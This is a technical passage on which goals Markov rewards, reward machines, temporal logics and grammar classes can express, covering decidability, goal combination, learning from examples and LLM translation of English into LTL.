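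## Objectives that rank policies and cannot be written as a set of runs

A formal language sorts single runs into successes and failures. But a learning agent has to choose between policies, and in an uncertain environment each policy produces a probability distribution over runs. A designer can use a language to rank policies by the probability that their run belongs to it. Some objectives are rankings that no language produces in this way, whatever its type in the Chomsky hierarchy, so extra memory does not help.

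The restriction comes from the way probabilities average. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows policy A or policy B. Its probability of success is halfway between the probabilities for A and B. The same is true of its expected reward, whatever reward each run earns. If A and B are equally good, the coin-tossing policy must therefore be as good as they are.

### Four goals that no set of runs captures

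Suppose the chance of failure must not exceed 1%. A robot can take a safe route or a shortcut that fails 3% of the time. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, it fails with probability 0.03q, so every q up to 1/3 is acceptable. All acceptable values should tie, and all others should rank lower. Ranking policies by the probability that the run belongs to a given language cannot produce this order, because that probability changes at a constant rate as q rises. If q = 0 and q = 0.1 tie, that rate is zero, so q = 1 ties with them too, although it exceeds the 1% limit.

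Minimising variance cannot be written as a set of runs either, for a similar reason. One policy always delivers in 10 minutes, another always delivers in 20, and a third tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The variances of their delivery times are 0, 0 and 25. The first two policies tie for best, so any ranking based on a set of runs would make the third equally good, but its variance is higher.

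A third goal is to keep a safe option available, for example by staying where the charger is always within reach. A run records what the robot did but not what it could have done. Suppose that in one building a robot can wait in the hall or go to the charger, while in another the charger room is locked and the robot can only wait. A robot that waits forever produces the same run in both buildings but achieves the goal only in the first. A designer who knows the building can turn the goal back into a set of runs by defining an event "charger within reach" and requiring it at every step, but that set is different for each building.

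The last goal is secrecy. A hospital robot makes one trip per run, carrying either medicine or linen through the left or the right corridor. A visitor who sees which corridor it takes must not be able to tell what it is carrying. A robot that always goes left meets this goal, and so does one that always goes right. If a third robot goes left with medicine and right with linen, its route reveals its cargo. Yet each of its runs is also a run of one of the first two robots, so any set of acceptable runs that includes all of theirs also includes all of the third robot's.

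Three of these goals have formulas in richer logics:

| Goal | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Fail with probability at most 1% | P≥0.99(G¬fail) | probabilistic computation tree logic |
| Keep the charger within reach | AG EF charger | computation tree logic |
| Look the same on every run | ∀r ∀r′ G(leftᵣ ↔ leftᵣ′) | HyperLTL |

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic in 1981. It is a branching-time logic, meaning that its formulas describe the tree of possible futures instead of a single run. A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation", so AG EF charger requires that, wherever the robot goes, some continuation still reaches the charger. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson's probabilistic version replaces A and E with bounds on probability. These logics have no operator for variance, which researchers usually treat as a risk-sensitive objective.

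Secrecy is a hyperproperty, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced in 2008 for a set of sets of runs. A policy satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets. HyperLTL extends LTL with variables that stand for whole runs. The formula in the table is stricter than necessary, since it rejects a robot that chooses a corridor by coin toss whatever it carries. A weaker formula could require every run with medicine to have a matching run with linen, and vice versa. It would accept the coin-tossing robot, but also one that goes left 99% of the time with medicine and 1% of the time with linen. Ruling out the second robot requires a logic that compares probabilities across runs, such as HyperPCTL.

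### Three notions of a task

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for finite environments and Markov rewards. They consider three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse;
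- a partial ordering of policies, which the expected returns must match;
- a partial ordering of state-action sequences of a fixed length, which their discounted returns must match.

A partial ordering of policies can rank bad policies against each other, which naming only the optimal policy does not do. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, for example, a partial ordering can rank standing still above walking into the fire.

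For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found examples that no Markov reward expresses. In one example, the acceptable policies are those that always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the robot sometimes slips, so that each of these four policies can reach every cell. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so every policy is optimal, including unacceptable ones that zigzag.

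Their simplest example works for all three kinds. It can be pictured as a cleaning robot that moves back and forth between rooms A and B and can vacuum or mop in each. The acceptable policies vacuum one room and mop the other. With a Markov reward, each policy's return is the sum of a part earned in A and a part earned in B, so

V(vacuum A, mop B) + V(mop A, vacuum B) = V(vacuum both) + V(mop both).

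The two acceptable policies cannot both be better than the other two. The same equation rules out the ordering that ranks "vacuum A, mop B" first, "mop A, vacuum B" second and the other two last. The equation also holds for the returns of two-step sequences with one action in each room, so no Markov reward can rank the mixed sequences above the uniform ones.

A reward machine can solve the cleaning problem with one bit of memory, by remembering the robot's last action and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. It can't solve the secrecy problem, although the arithmetic is the same, because each run shows what the robot does with only one kind of cargo.

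Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose every policy is acceptable except "mop both". If the three acceptable policies have equal returns, the equation gives "mop both" the same return. Under the looser standard, a reward for vacuuming and none for mopping is enough.

### Testing whether a reward exists

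Abel and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a Markov reward expresses a task in a known environment, and can construct the reward if there is one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable or fringe policy, compute the expected discounted number of times ρ(s, a) that it takes action a in state s. Its return is then the sum of R(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in the unknown rewards R.
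3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Checking the fringe is enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without lowering the return. A sequence of these changes that starts from an unacceptable policy must include a fringe policy before it reaches an acceptable one. The starting policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, which is worse than the acceptable ones.

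"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the task description. A grid of 108 cells with four moves has 4¹⁰⁸ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁵, so nobody could write out an ordering of them all. The algorithm also needs rewards that can be any real number. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when only finitely many reward values are available.

The designer must also know the environment. Suppose a robot should press the green button in room 1 and the red button in room 2. In one building, green keeps the robot where it is and red moves it to the other room. In a second building, the effects are swapped. If the reward depends only on the room, it must be higher for room 1 in the first building and higher for room 2 in the second, so a reward that works in one building fails in the other.

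To estimate how many tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. They give no overall percentage, but the expressible share was below 100% in nearly every setting. It fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another, and it was higher under the looser standard.

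When every policy can reach every state, a simple rule explains these trends. A set of policies is expressible exactly when it can be defined by choosing which actions to allow in each state and accepting every policy that uses only allowed actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others expresses any such set. No other set can be expressed, because optimal actions in different states can always be combined into an optimal policy. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 have this form. Among sets of two policies, one in ten does.

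The tiny share of expressible tasks is less alarming than it looks, because most sets of policies are arbitrary lists that no designer would want, and a set with a single policy is always expressible. A random sample shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all conceivable ones, but it doesn't measure how often designers meet them.

### When preferences reduce to a reward

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s gives conditions under which preferences do reduce to numbers. Suppose only finitely many runs are possible, and someone has preferences over probability distributions on them. Each run can be given a number such that the preferences follow the expected value exactly when four axioms hold:

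- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

The 1% limit violates independence. It ranks a policy that never fails above one that always fails. But if a coin toss replaces each policy with certain failure half the time, both mixtures exceed the limit and tie. "Avoid injuries first, and only then save time" violates continuity. It ranks a slow, safe delivery below a fast, safe one, but above any mixture of the fast one with an injury, however unlikely the injury.

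The theorem gives a number for each whole run, which is weaker than a Markov reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what else is needed. They begin with preferences over outcomes. One policy is preferable to another if, from some time onwards, its distribution over outcomes is always preferable. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this work and two similar papers add slightly different axioms to the original four. In all three, the result is a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from one transition to the next. The return of a run that starts with transition t and continues with h then has the form

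G(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)G(h).

If γ(t) is positive, adding the same first step to two futures cannot reverse their ranking. The coffee goal violates this condition if the state records only the robot's position. Visiting the coffee machine and then the office is better than going straight to the office, but if the robot gets coffee on the step before, going straight to the office is better because it delivers the coffee sooner. Adding "has coffee" to the state removes the conflict.

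The cleaning task also violates the condition, because the better action in room B depends on what the robot did in room A. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples cannot arise from preferences over outcomes at all. In that example, one policy is acceptable and another is not, although they differ only in a state that neither reaches and so have identical outcomes.

### Multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks

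*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that each of these three classes contains tasks that Markov rewards cannot express.

A multi-objective task combines several quantities. Suppose the robot with the shortcut should deliver as quickly as possible while failing at most 1% of the time. The shortcut adds a 3% chance of failure, so the robot should take it one time in three. No Markov reward makes this policy uniquely optimal, because the expected return changes at a constant rate with q, the probability of taking the shortcut. The best value of q is therefore 0 or 1, unless all values tie. For example, if the shortcut saves six minutes and each minute is worth one unit of reward, a penalty of more than 200 for failure makes the robot always avoid the shortcut, and a smaller penalty makes it always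 take it.

Some risk-sensitive tasks can be expressed if the reward has memory. If a robot's performance is the square root of the number of parcels it delivers, the second parcel is worth less than the first. A reward that ignores earlier deliveries cannot express this, but one that counts them can, by giving √(n + 1) − √n for the next parcel after n. However, no reward can express the goal of minimising variance, no matter how much memory it has.

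A modal task concerns what the agent could do, such as staying where it could still reach its charger. Rewarding this is difficult because the designer has to write the reward before knowing which doors are locked, and therefore which places the agent can reach the charger from.

Using several rewards helps with some of these tasks. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if each of several expected returns reaches a lower bound. He proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards and bounds picks out that set. For the cleaning robot, if we ignore discounting, one reward could count vacuumed rooms and the other mopped rooms, with a minimum of one each per round. However, the method does not work in every case. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to vacuum or mop meets both minimums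 on average, but it treats the two rooms alike half the time.

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a scalar reward is enough to drive most of the behaviour seen in natural and artificial intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that developing and aligning general AI requires multi-objective rewards. The theorems do not settle this related dispute, because an agent could learn a wide range of abilities from one reward even if that reward ranks some policies wrongly.

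### Comparing seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare the policy rankings that 17 formalisms for specifying objectives can produce. In a given environment, each specification must rank all policies, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. They chose rankings because training often fails to find an optimal policy, so the order of suboptimal policies also matters.

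The paper settles all 17² = 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, counting each formalism's comparison with itself. Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward (the long-run average reward per step) are all less expressive than the formalism that gives each run an arbitrary number. Even that formalism cannot express the 1% limit, but a threshold applied to an expected return can.

Some results depend on unlimited precision. For example, applying an arbitrary function to each run's discounted return is as expressive as giving each run an arbitrary number. To prove this, Subramani and colleagues give every transition a different reward and choose a discount factor so small that no two runs have the same return. The return then encodes the entire run, much as a counter can encode a stack. With ten possible transitions, the discount factor must be below 0.1, so a computer would soon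 round away the rewards from later steps.

Three of their proofs separate reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward. A guard robot that leaves its post with probability α at each step and can never return can illustrate the first. In the desired ranking, α = 0 is best and all other values tie. The LTL goal "never leave" gives this ranking, because even a tiny chance of leaving at each step makes the robot certain to leave eventually. Limit-average reward also gives this ranking if the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at its post.

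No reward machine can produce this ranking, because its rewards are discounted. A small α rarely affects the early steps, and later steps count for little, so the expected return at α = 0 is the limit of the expected returns as α shrinks to 0. If every positive α has the same expected return, α = 0 must have it too. With a reward of 1 per step at the post and γ = 0.99, the expected return is 100 for α = 0, about 99.99 for α = 0.000001, and about 50 for α = 0.01.

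The second proof shows that LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in an environment with no randomness. Each policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or does not, so at least two of the three policies tie. A Markov reward, and hence a reward machine, can rank them strictly by giving them 1, 0 and −1 per step, and so can limit-average reward.

In the third case, an upper and a lower route lead to the same final room, where the robot stays forever. Limit-average reward cannot rank one route above the other, because finitely many early steps do not affect the average. A reward machine can reward taking the upper route, and an LTL formula can require it.

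| Ranking | Reward machine | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving beats every chance of leaving, and those tie | no | yes | yes |
| Three policies in strict order, no randomness | yes | no | yes |
| One of two routes to the same final room is better | yes | yes | no |

Combining these examples gives, for each of the three formalisms, a ranking that only it can express. Only reward machines can strictly rank three routes to the same room. Only LTL can rank policies by the probability of taking the upper route to the post and then staying there forever. Only limit-average reward can rank a good way of standing guard above a poor way, and both above any policy that might ever leave.

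### Are reward machines less expressive than LTL?

On finite runs, reward machines are strictly more expressive than LTLf. They can reward any regular goal, while LTLf can express only the star-free ones, which exclude goals such as checking a gauge at every second step.

On infinite runs, LTL can express some goals that reward machines with discounted rewards cannot, such as the patrol goal GFa, "visit room A infinitely often". Shao, who uses LTL for high-level objectives, calls it highly expressive and gives as examples periodic tasks and reaching a target while avoiding hazards over an infinite horizon. Suppose a reward machine gave every run that satisfies GFa a return of at least c, and every other run less. Take a run that never visits A, and change it so that the robot visits A regularly from some late step on. If that step is late enough, discounting makes the change in return smaller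 than the gap between the original return and c, so the return stays below c even though the run now satisfies the goal. Requiring a return above c, instead of at least c, also fails, because a run that satisfies the goal keeps a return above c if it is changed so that the robot stops visiting A late enough.

Some LTL goals therefore have no reward machine, but reward machines can also express some goals that LTL cannot. For example, a machine that gives −1 for each missed check at an even step and 0 otherwise gives a return of 0 to exactly the runs that satisfy the gauge goal, and no LTL formula picks out those runs. Reward machines fail on GFa because of discounting, not finite memory, since a Büchi automaton also has finitely many states and recognises this goal.

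LTL and reward machines can each express policy orderings that the other cannot, such as the guard's ranking for LTL and the ranking of three routes for reward machines.

### What the restriction to stationary policies changes

Subramani and colleagues compare only stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone, possibly at random. Their reason is that common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only such policies.

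The negative results still hold if policies may depend on history. If a formalism cannot produce a particular ranking of the stationary policies, it cannot produce any ranking of a larger set of policies that orders the stationary ones the same way. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward therefore remain incomparable.

Some positive results, however, hold only for stationary policies. For these policies, the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs determines the distribution over runs, so an ordering based on those numbers can express anything that a reward machine can. Now suppose a robot in a single room tosses a coin once to choose between vacuuming and mopping. One policy repeats the chosen action forever, and another alternates between the two actions. Neither policy is stationary, because each depends on the previous action. Under both, each action has probability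 ½ at every step, so the expected numbers are identical. But a reward machine that gives 1 for every change of action gives the repeating policy nothing and the alternating policy a reward at every step after the first.

The restriction also excludes the policies that reward machines are meant to train. The coffee robot's policy, for example, is stationary only in the product process. For history-dependent policies, Subramani and colleagues leave several comparisons open, including whether a function of several expected Markov returns can still express every LTL ranking.

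## What expressive power costs in checking, combining and learning goals

Extra memory makes more goals expressible but makes specifications harder to analyse. Before training, a designer may want to know whether a given run satisfies a goal, whether any run can, whether two specifications mean the same thing, and whether one implies the other. The designer may also want to join goals with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, "yes" means that some algorithm gives the right answer for every goal in the class. The last column lists the connectives that, when applied to goals in the class, always produce another goal in the class.

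| Class | Does this run satisfy it? | Can any run satisfy it? | Do two mean the same? | Does one imply the other? | Closed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | yes | yes | yes | yes | and, or, not |
| Deterministic context-free | yes | yes | yes | no | not |
| Context-free | yes | yes | no | no | or |
| Context-sensitive | yes | no | no | no | and, or, not |
| Type 0 | no | no | no | no | and, or |

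An agent in training needs only the first answer, because its reward depends on the run it has just produced. The other answers help the designer find mistakes in the specification.

### Checking a goal for mistakes

For regular goals, all the questions reduce to one search. Goal K implies goal L exactly when no run satisfies K but violates L. To check this, the designer swaps the accepting and non-accepting states of a deterministic automaton for L, so that it accepts the runs that violate L. The designer then runs it in parallel with an automaton for K and searches for a reachable pair of accepting states, which exists only if K does not imply L.

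Suppose a designer expects every successful run of the coffee-and-mail task to be a success for the coffee task too. The automata have six and four states, so the search for a counterexample covers at most 24 pairs of states. It finds como, in which the robot takes coffee to the office, fetches the mail and returns to the office. The coffee task rejects this run because it accepts only runs that end at the first office visit after the coffee.

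For a context-free goal, an algorithm can still tell whether any run satisfies it. The algorithm marks every nonterminal that has a rule with only letters and marked nonterminals on the right, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the maze grammar, it marks P because of the rule P → t, then marks the start symbol S because of S → Px, so some run satisfies the goal. If the designer forgets the rule P → t, the algorithm marks nothing, and no run can satisfy the goal.

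Comparing two such goals is much harder. Suppose a robot scans some numbered tags, reports at a desk (d) and then walks a route. Each tag stands for a short stretch of landmarks, and the robot must walk these stretches in the reverse of the order in which it scanned the tags. A stack machine can check this without guessing, by storing the tags and removing them one at a time. Now take two goals of this kind with different codebooks:

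| Tag | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | baa |
| 2 | ab | aa |
| 3 | bba | bb |

The run 1323dbbaabbbaa satisfies both goals, because the stretches for 3, 2, 3 and 1 join to form bbaabbbaa in either codebook. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of codebooks, whether such a match exists.

Two of the table's undecidability results follow from a third: no algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free goals, K and L, have a run in common. K and L share no run exactly when K implies "not L", which is also deterministic context-free, so implication is undecidable for this class. They also share no run exactly when the context-free goal "not K or not L" accepts every run, and so means the same as the context-free goal that accepts everything. No algorithm can therefore decide whether two context-free goals mean the same.

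In 1966 Seymour Ginsburg and Sheila Greibach asked whether an algorithm can decide if two deterministic context-free goals are equivalent, and in 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that one exists. Implication between such goals is undecidable. K implies L exactly when "K and L" is equivalent to K, but "K and L" may not be a deterministic context-free goal, so the equivalence algorithm does not apply. Sénizergues's result has little practical use so far, because the known bounds on the running time grow as a tower of exponentials. Richard Stearns showed in 1967 that a designer can decide whether a deterministic pushdown automaton recognises a regular goal, in which case an ordinary reward machine would be enough.

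A linear bounded automaton can check whether a run is the complete record of a halting computation by a given program. An algorithm that could decide whether some run satisfies a given context-sensitive goal could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### Combining goals

Take the task of collecting mail, making one coffee per item and delivering everything, and write a for an item of mail, b for a coffee and c for a delivery. "One coffee for each item of mail" allows the runs aⁿbⁿcᵐ, and "one delivery for each coffee" allows aᵐbⁿcⁿ, where m and n are at least 1. Five rules generate the first:

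S → TC, T → aTb, T → ab, C → cC, C → c

A similar grammar generates the second goal. A deterministic stack machine can also recognize each goal. The first machine stores the a's and removes one for each b, and the second stores the b's and removes one for each c.

Together the goals require aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free. A machine that uses its stack to match the b's against the a's has emptied it by the time it reaches the c's, so it has nothing left to check them against. The pumping lemma shows that no other way of using the stack works either. In the run aᵖbᵖcᵖ, no stretch of p letters contains both a's and c's, so repeating the parts that a grammar can repeat changes the counts of at most two letters and leaves the three counts unequal.

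The rest of the closure column for these two classes follows from the fact that neither is closed under "and". Since "K and L" means the same as "not (not K or not L)", any class closed under both "or" and "not" is also closed under "and". Context-free goals are closed under "or", because a new start symbol can lead to either of two grammars, so they cannot be closed under "not". Deterministic context-free goals are closed under "not", so they cannot be closed under "or". Visibly pushdown goals are closed under all three operations because their automata push and pop at the same points in the input.

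The designer can still train an agent on both goals by running two pushdown reward machines side by side, each with its own stack, and adding their rewards. However, no algorithm can determine for every such pair of machines whether any run earns both rewards.

Adding a regular safety rule avoids this problem. Suppose the robot that must retrace its path through the maze must also never enter a flooded cell. A two-state automaton can check the rule, and running it alongside the four-state pushdown machine gives an eight-state machine that still has only one stack. The combined goal remains deterministic context-free, so the designer can test whether any run satisfies it. For many safety requirements, the designer mainly needs to know whether a context-free goal already implies a regular rule. This can be tested by combining the goal with the rule's negation and checking that no run satisfies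 both.

Counters are easier to combine than stacks. Two counting automata that make one move per action can be merged into a third that has the counters of both, so these goals are closed under all three connectives. But with two counters, no algorithm can decide in general whether any run satisfies the goal, because the automaton can carry out one step of an arbitrary program for each letter it reads and accept when the program halts. This is true even though such an automaton has too little time to check a long return trip.

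### Planning in a known environment

A goal that some run satisfies may still be impossible to achieve in a particular building. In *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, Kini and Viswanathan frame planning as the question of whether there is a policy under which a run satisfies a formula with probability greater than a threshold θ, or at least θ. The policy may depend on history.

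*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) settled the main case of planning for LTL goals in finite environments. The problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. It is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. The growth comes from turning the formula into a deterministic automaton. If the designer supplies such an automaton, planning takes time polynomial in the size of the product of the environment and the automaton.

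Choosing a weaker logic makes some problems easier but not others. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) shows that deciding whether some policy satisfies a formula with probability 1 is complete for doubly exponential time, even if the logic's only temporal operators are "eventually" and its past counterpart "once". Deciding whether every policy satisfies a formula with probability 1 is only co-NP-complete for first-order logic with two variables and the order of steps.

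When checking a goal requires a stack, planning for it can be undecidable. Suppose a robot must walk out past landmarks of its choice, come back past the same landmarks in reverse order, and finish in the right room. Its moves on the way out are predictable, but on the way back each landmark moves it at random between a few rooms. The robot can see where it lands, but it can't act on this, because changing its route would break the rule about reversing it. By choosing its route out, it has in effect chosen a string of letters in advance for a machine that reacts to each letter at random. For such machines, called probabilistic finite automata, no algorithm can decide whether some string succeeds with more than a given probability.

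Etessami and Yannakakis use the same connection in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* to prove that, for recursive decision processes whose components have several exits, no algorithm can decide whether the best probability of finishing at a given exit reaches a threshold. No algorithm can approximate this probability either, because for any fixed ε above 0, none can tell a best probability of 1 from one below ε.

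If every component has a single exit, the threshold question becomes decidable in polynomial space, but only for the goal of finishing. Etessami and Yannakakis also give a fixed LTL goal for which no algorithm can decide whether a given single-exit process has a policy that achieves the goal with probability 1. A simple goal therefore does not guarantee decidability if the environment has a stack.

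Discounting makes approximation possible again. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, everything after step H is worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this falls below 0.01 after 66 steps, and with γ = 0.99 after 917. A planner can ignore later steps, which leaves a finite process with a limited stack. Hahn and colleagues prove that an agent can also learn the optimal value to within any ε from samples, though not necessarily efficiently. Whether some policy exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable in their setting, even when every policy finishes in finite expected time. Discounting helps because it changes the objective. A very long outward route becomes almost worthless, even if it gives the robot its best chance of finishing in the right room.

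The next table assumes a finite environment that the designer knows. The last column covers a reward of 1 for the first success.

| Goal | Planning without chance | Planning with chance | Discounted value to within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, given as a deterministic automaton | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Deterministic context-free | polynomial time | undecidable | computable |
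| Context-free | polynomial time | undecidable | computable |
| Context-sensitive | undecidable | undecidable | computable |
| Type 0 | undecidable | undecidable | not computable in general |

An agent that has to discover the transition probabilities also faces the limits on learning LTL goals that Yang and colleagues proved.

### Learning a goal from examples

Instead of writing a specification, a designer can show the learner examples of successful runs. E. Mark Gold studied learning languages from examples in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner sees examples one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes that guess.

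Gold proved that no learner can do this from successful runs alone for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Even the regular languages are such a class. Suppose a learner could identify every finite goal, and also an infinite goal with the runs r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. If it sees only r₁, repeatedly, it must eventually guess that r₁ is the only success. If it then sees r₂ as well, with both runs repeated, it must eventually guess exactly those two. Adding the remaining runs in the same way shows the learner every run of the infinite goal, but it changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies that goal.

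Labelled failures remove this obstacle. The learner can go through a list of all specifications and guess the first one that fits all the examples so far. Gold showed that this works for a class that includes all context-sensitive languages. But the learner can't determine whether its current guess is final, and the list is far too long to search in practice.

Dana Angluin gave an efficient method for learning regular languages in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The learner may ask a teacher whether a particular run is a success and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a run that it misclassifies. The learner fills in a table of histories and continuations, like the one used earlier to show that the coffee-and-mail task needs six states.

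In the earlier goal of pressing a light's button an even number of times, let p stand for a press and n for a step without one. The learner queries five runs. The empty run, n and pp satisfy the goal, but p and pn do not. The histories so far fall into two groups, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton, which is correct. In general, every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner makes at most five wrong proposals for the six-state coffee-and-mail task.

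People can usually judge a single run but not a whole automaton. Instead of asking them whether its proposed automaton is correct, a learner can test the automaton on random runs, though this can miss rare mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the environment's rewards show which runs succeed, so the learner gets labels without a teacher. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Zhe Xu and colleagues, the agent trains with a guessed reward machine. Whenever the real rewards contradict the guess, the agent stores the run and a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of labelled examples is NP-complete, so this search is hard in the worst case.

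Learning from demonstrations again raises the problem of having examples of success but none of failure. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018) prefer goals that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour does. This rules out the goal "anything counts as success", which random behaviour always satisfies. But a goal that accepts only the demonstrated runs would score very well, so the designer has to limit the candidate goals in advance.

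Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed in 1995 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no general polynomial-time method for learning context-free grammars, which are one level above regular grammars, even if the learner can ask about individual runs. In 1990, however, Yasubumi Sakakibara gave a polynomial-time method that works if the learner is also shown how each example divides into nested parts. In the maze, the examples would have to show which move home undoes which move out. Inferring a pushdown reward machine from an agent's runs without such markings appears to be an open problem.

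### Translating plain language into formulas

Language models can also produce specifications, usually in LTL. Researchers can score the results automatically because equivalence of LTL formulas is decidable. The program Spot checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to a reference formula, even if the two are written differently.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 different LTL formulas at random and added rewritten versions of 578. They described each formula in four English wordings, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested and as their Büchi automata grew, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.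 When the sentences described a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude's accuracy was 48.4%.

Part of the error came from the test. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Random formulas also produce requirements that few people would give a robot, so the scores may understate performance on everyday instructions.

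In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on three sets of instructions. The first is about visiting places and handling objects, the second uses Bayat and colleagues' data with formula shapes that were not in the training set, and the third contains commands for a mine rover. The figures are percentages of correct translations.

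| Translator | Places and objects | Unseen formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

Their own translator runs on a small onboard computer. It chooses among fixed answers to questions such as whether the robot must avoid a place, rather than generating text, so its output is always a valid formula. The designers had listed the rover's eleven families of commands in advance, which helps explain the high scores. Even the best model was wrong about one time in four on unfamiliar formula shapes.

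A well-formed formula can have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the system's outputs were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. The best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, reached 15.4%, but it was already an old model by then. The system also checked that its formulas were satisfiable and non-trivial, and 86.2% of all outputs passed. These checks catch impossible goals, but they miss a formula that specifies the wrong room.

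Outside a benchmark, the user has no reference formula for comparison, so Bayat and colleagues translate the generated formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. Another option is to test the formula on example runs. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies runs that satisfy each specification and runs that violate it. It also reports a severe drop in accuracy when a system has to connect the words of an instruction to the events of a particular environment.

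Schön and colleagues point out that a translator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of intended goals that its output language can express. The same limit applies to LTL itself, which cannot express the gauge goal, so every LTL translation of that goal is wrong.

No comparable benchmark appears to exist for translating instructions into grammars, pushdown reward machines or counting automata. No scoring program like Spot could always give an answer for grammars, because their equivalence is undecidable. Such a program is possible in principle for deterministic pushdown machines, but the known time bounds are far too high. The closest comparison is translating plain language into ordinary programs, which researchers usually score by running tests. A user could check a specification for the maze task in the same way, with sample runs that should succeed and others that should fail.

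## How much expressive power practical tasks need

Designers usually set a maximum length for training episodes in advance. If no run has more than H steps, only finitely many runs are possible, so every goal is a finite set of runs and therefore regular. By this argument, a reward machine is always enough, and stacks and counters have no practical use.

### The case for regular languages

The proof uses the same automaton design for every goal. The automaton has one state for each possible history and accepts in the states whose histories achieve the goal. With the coffee robot's three letters and a limit of 20 steps, this takes 1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3²⁰ states, about 5.2 billion. The design works for return trips, inspection rounds, unmarked palindromes and even the order slip that carries a computer program. For slips of at most 20 letters, some finite automaton accepts exactly the runs in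 which the program halts, although building it requires knowing which of those programs halt.

Finite sets are also star-free, so LTLf can express them. Every real computer has finite memory, so any reward program that runs on one is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine.

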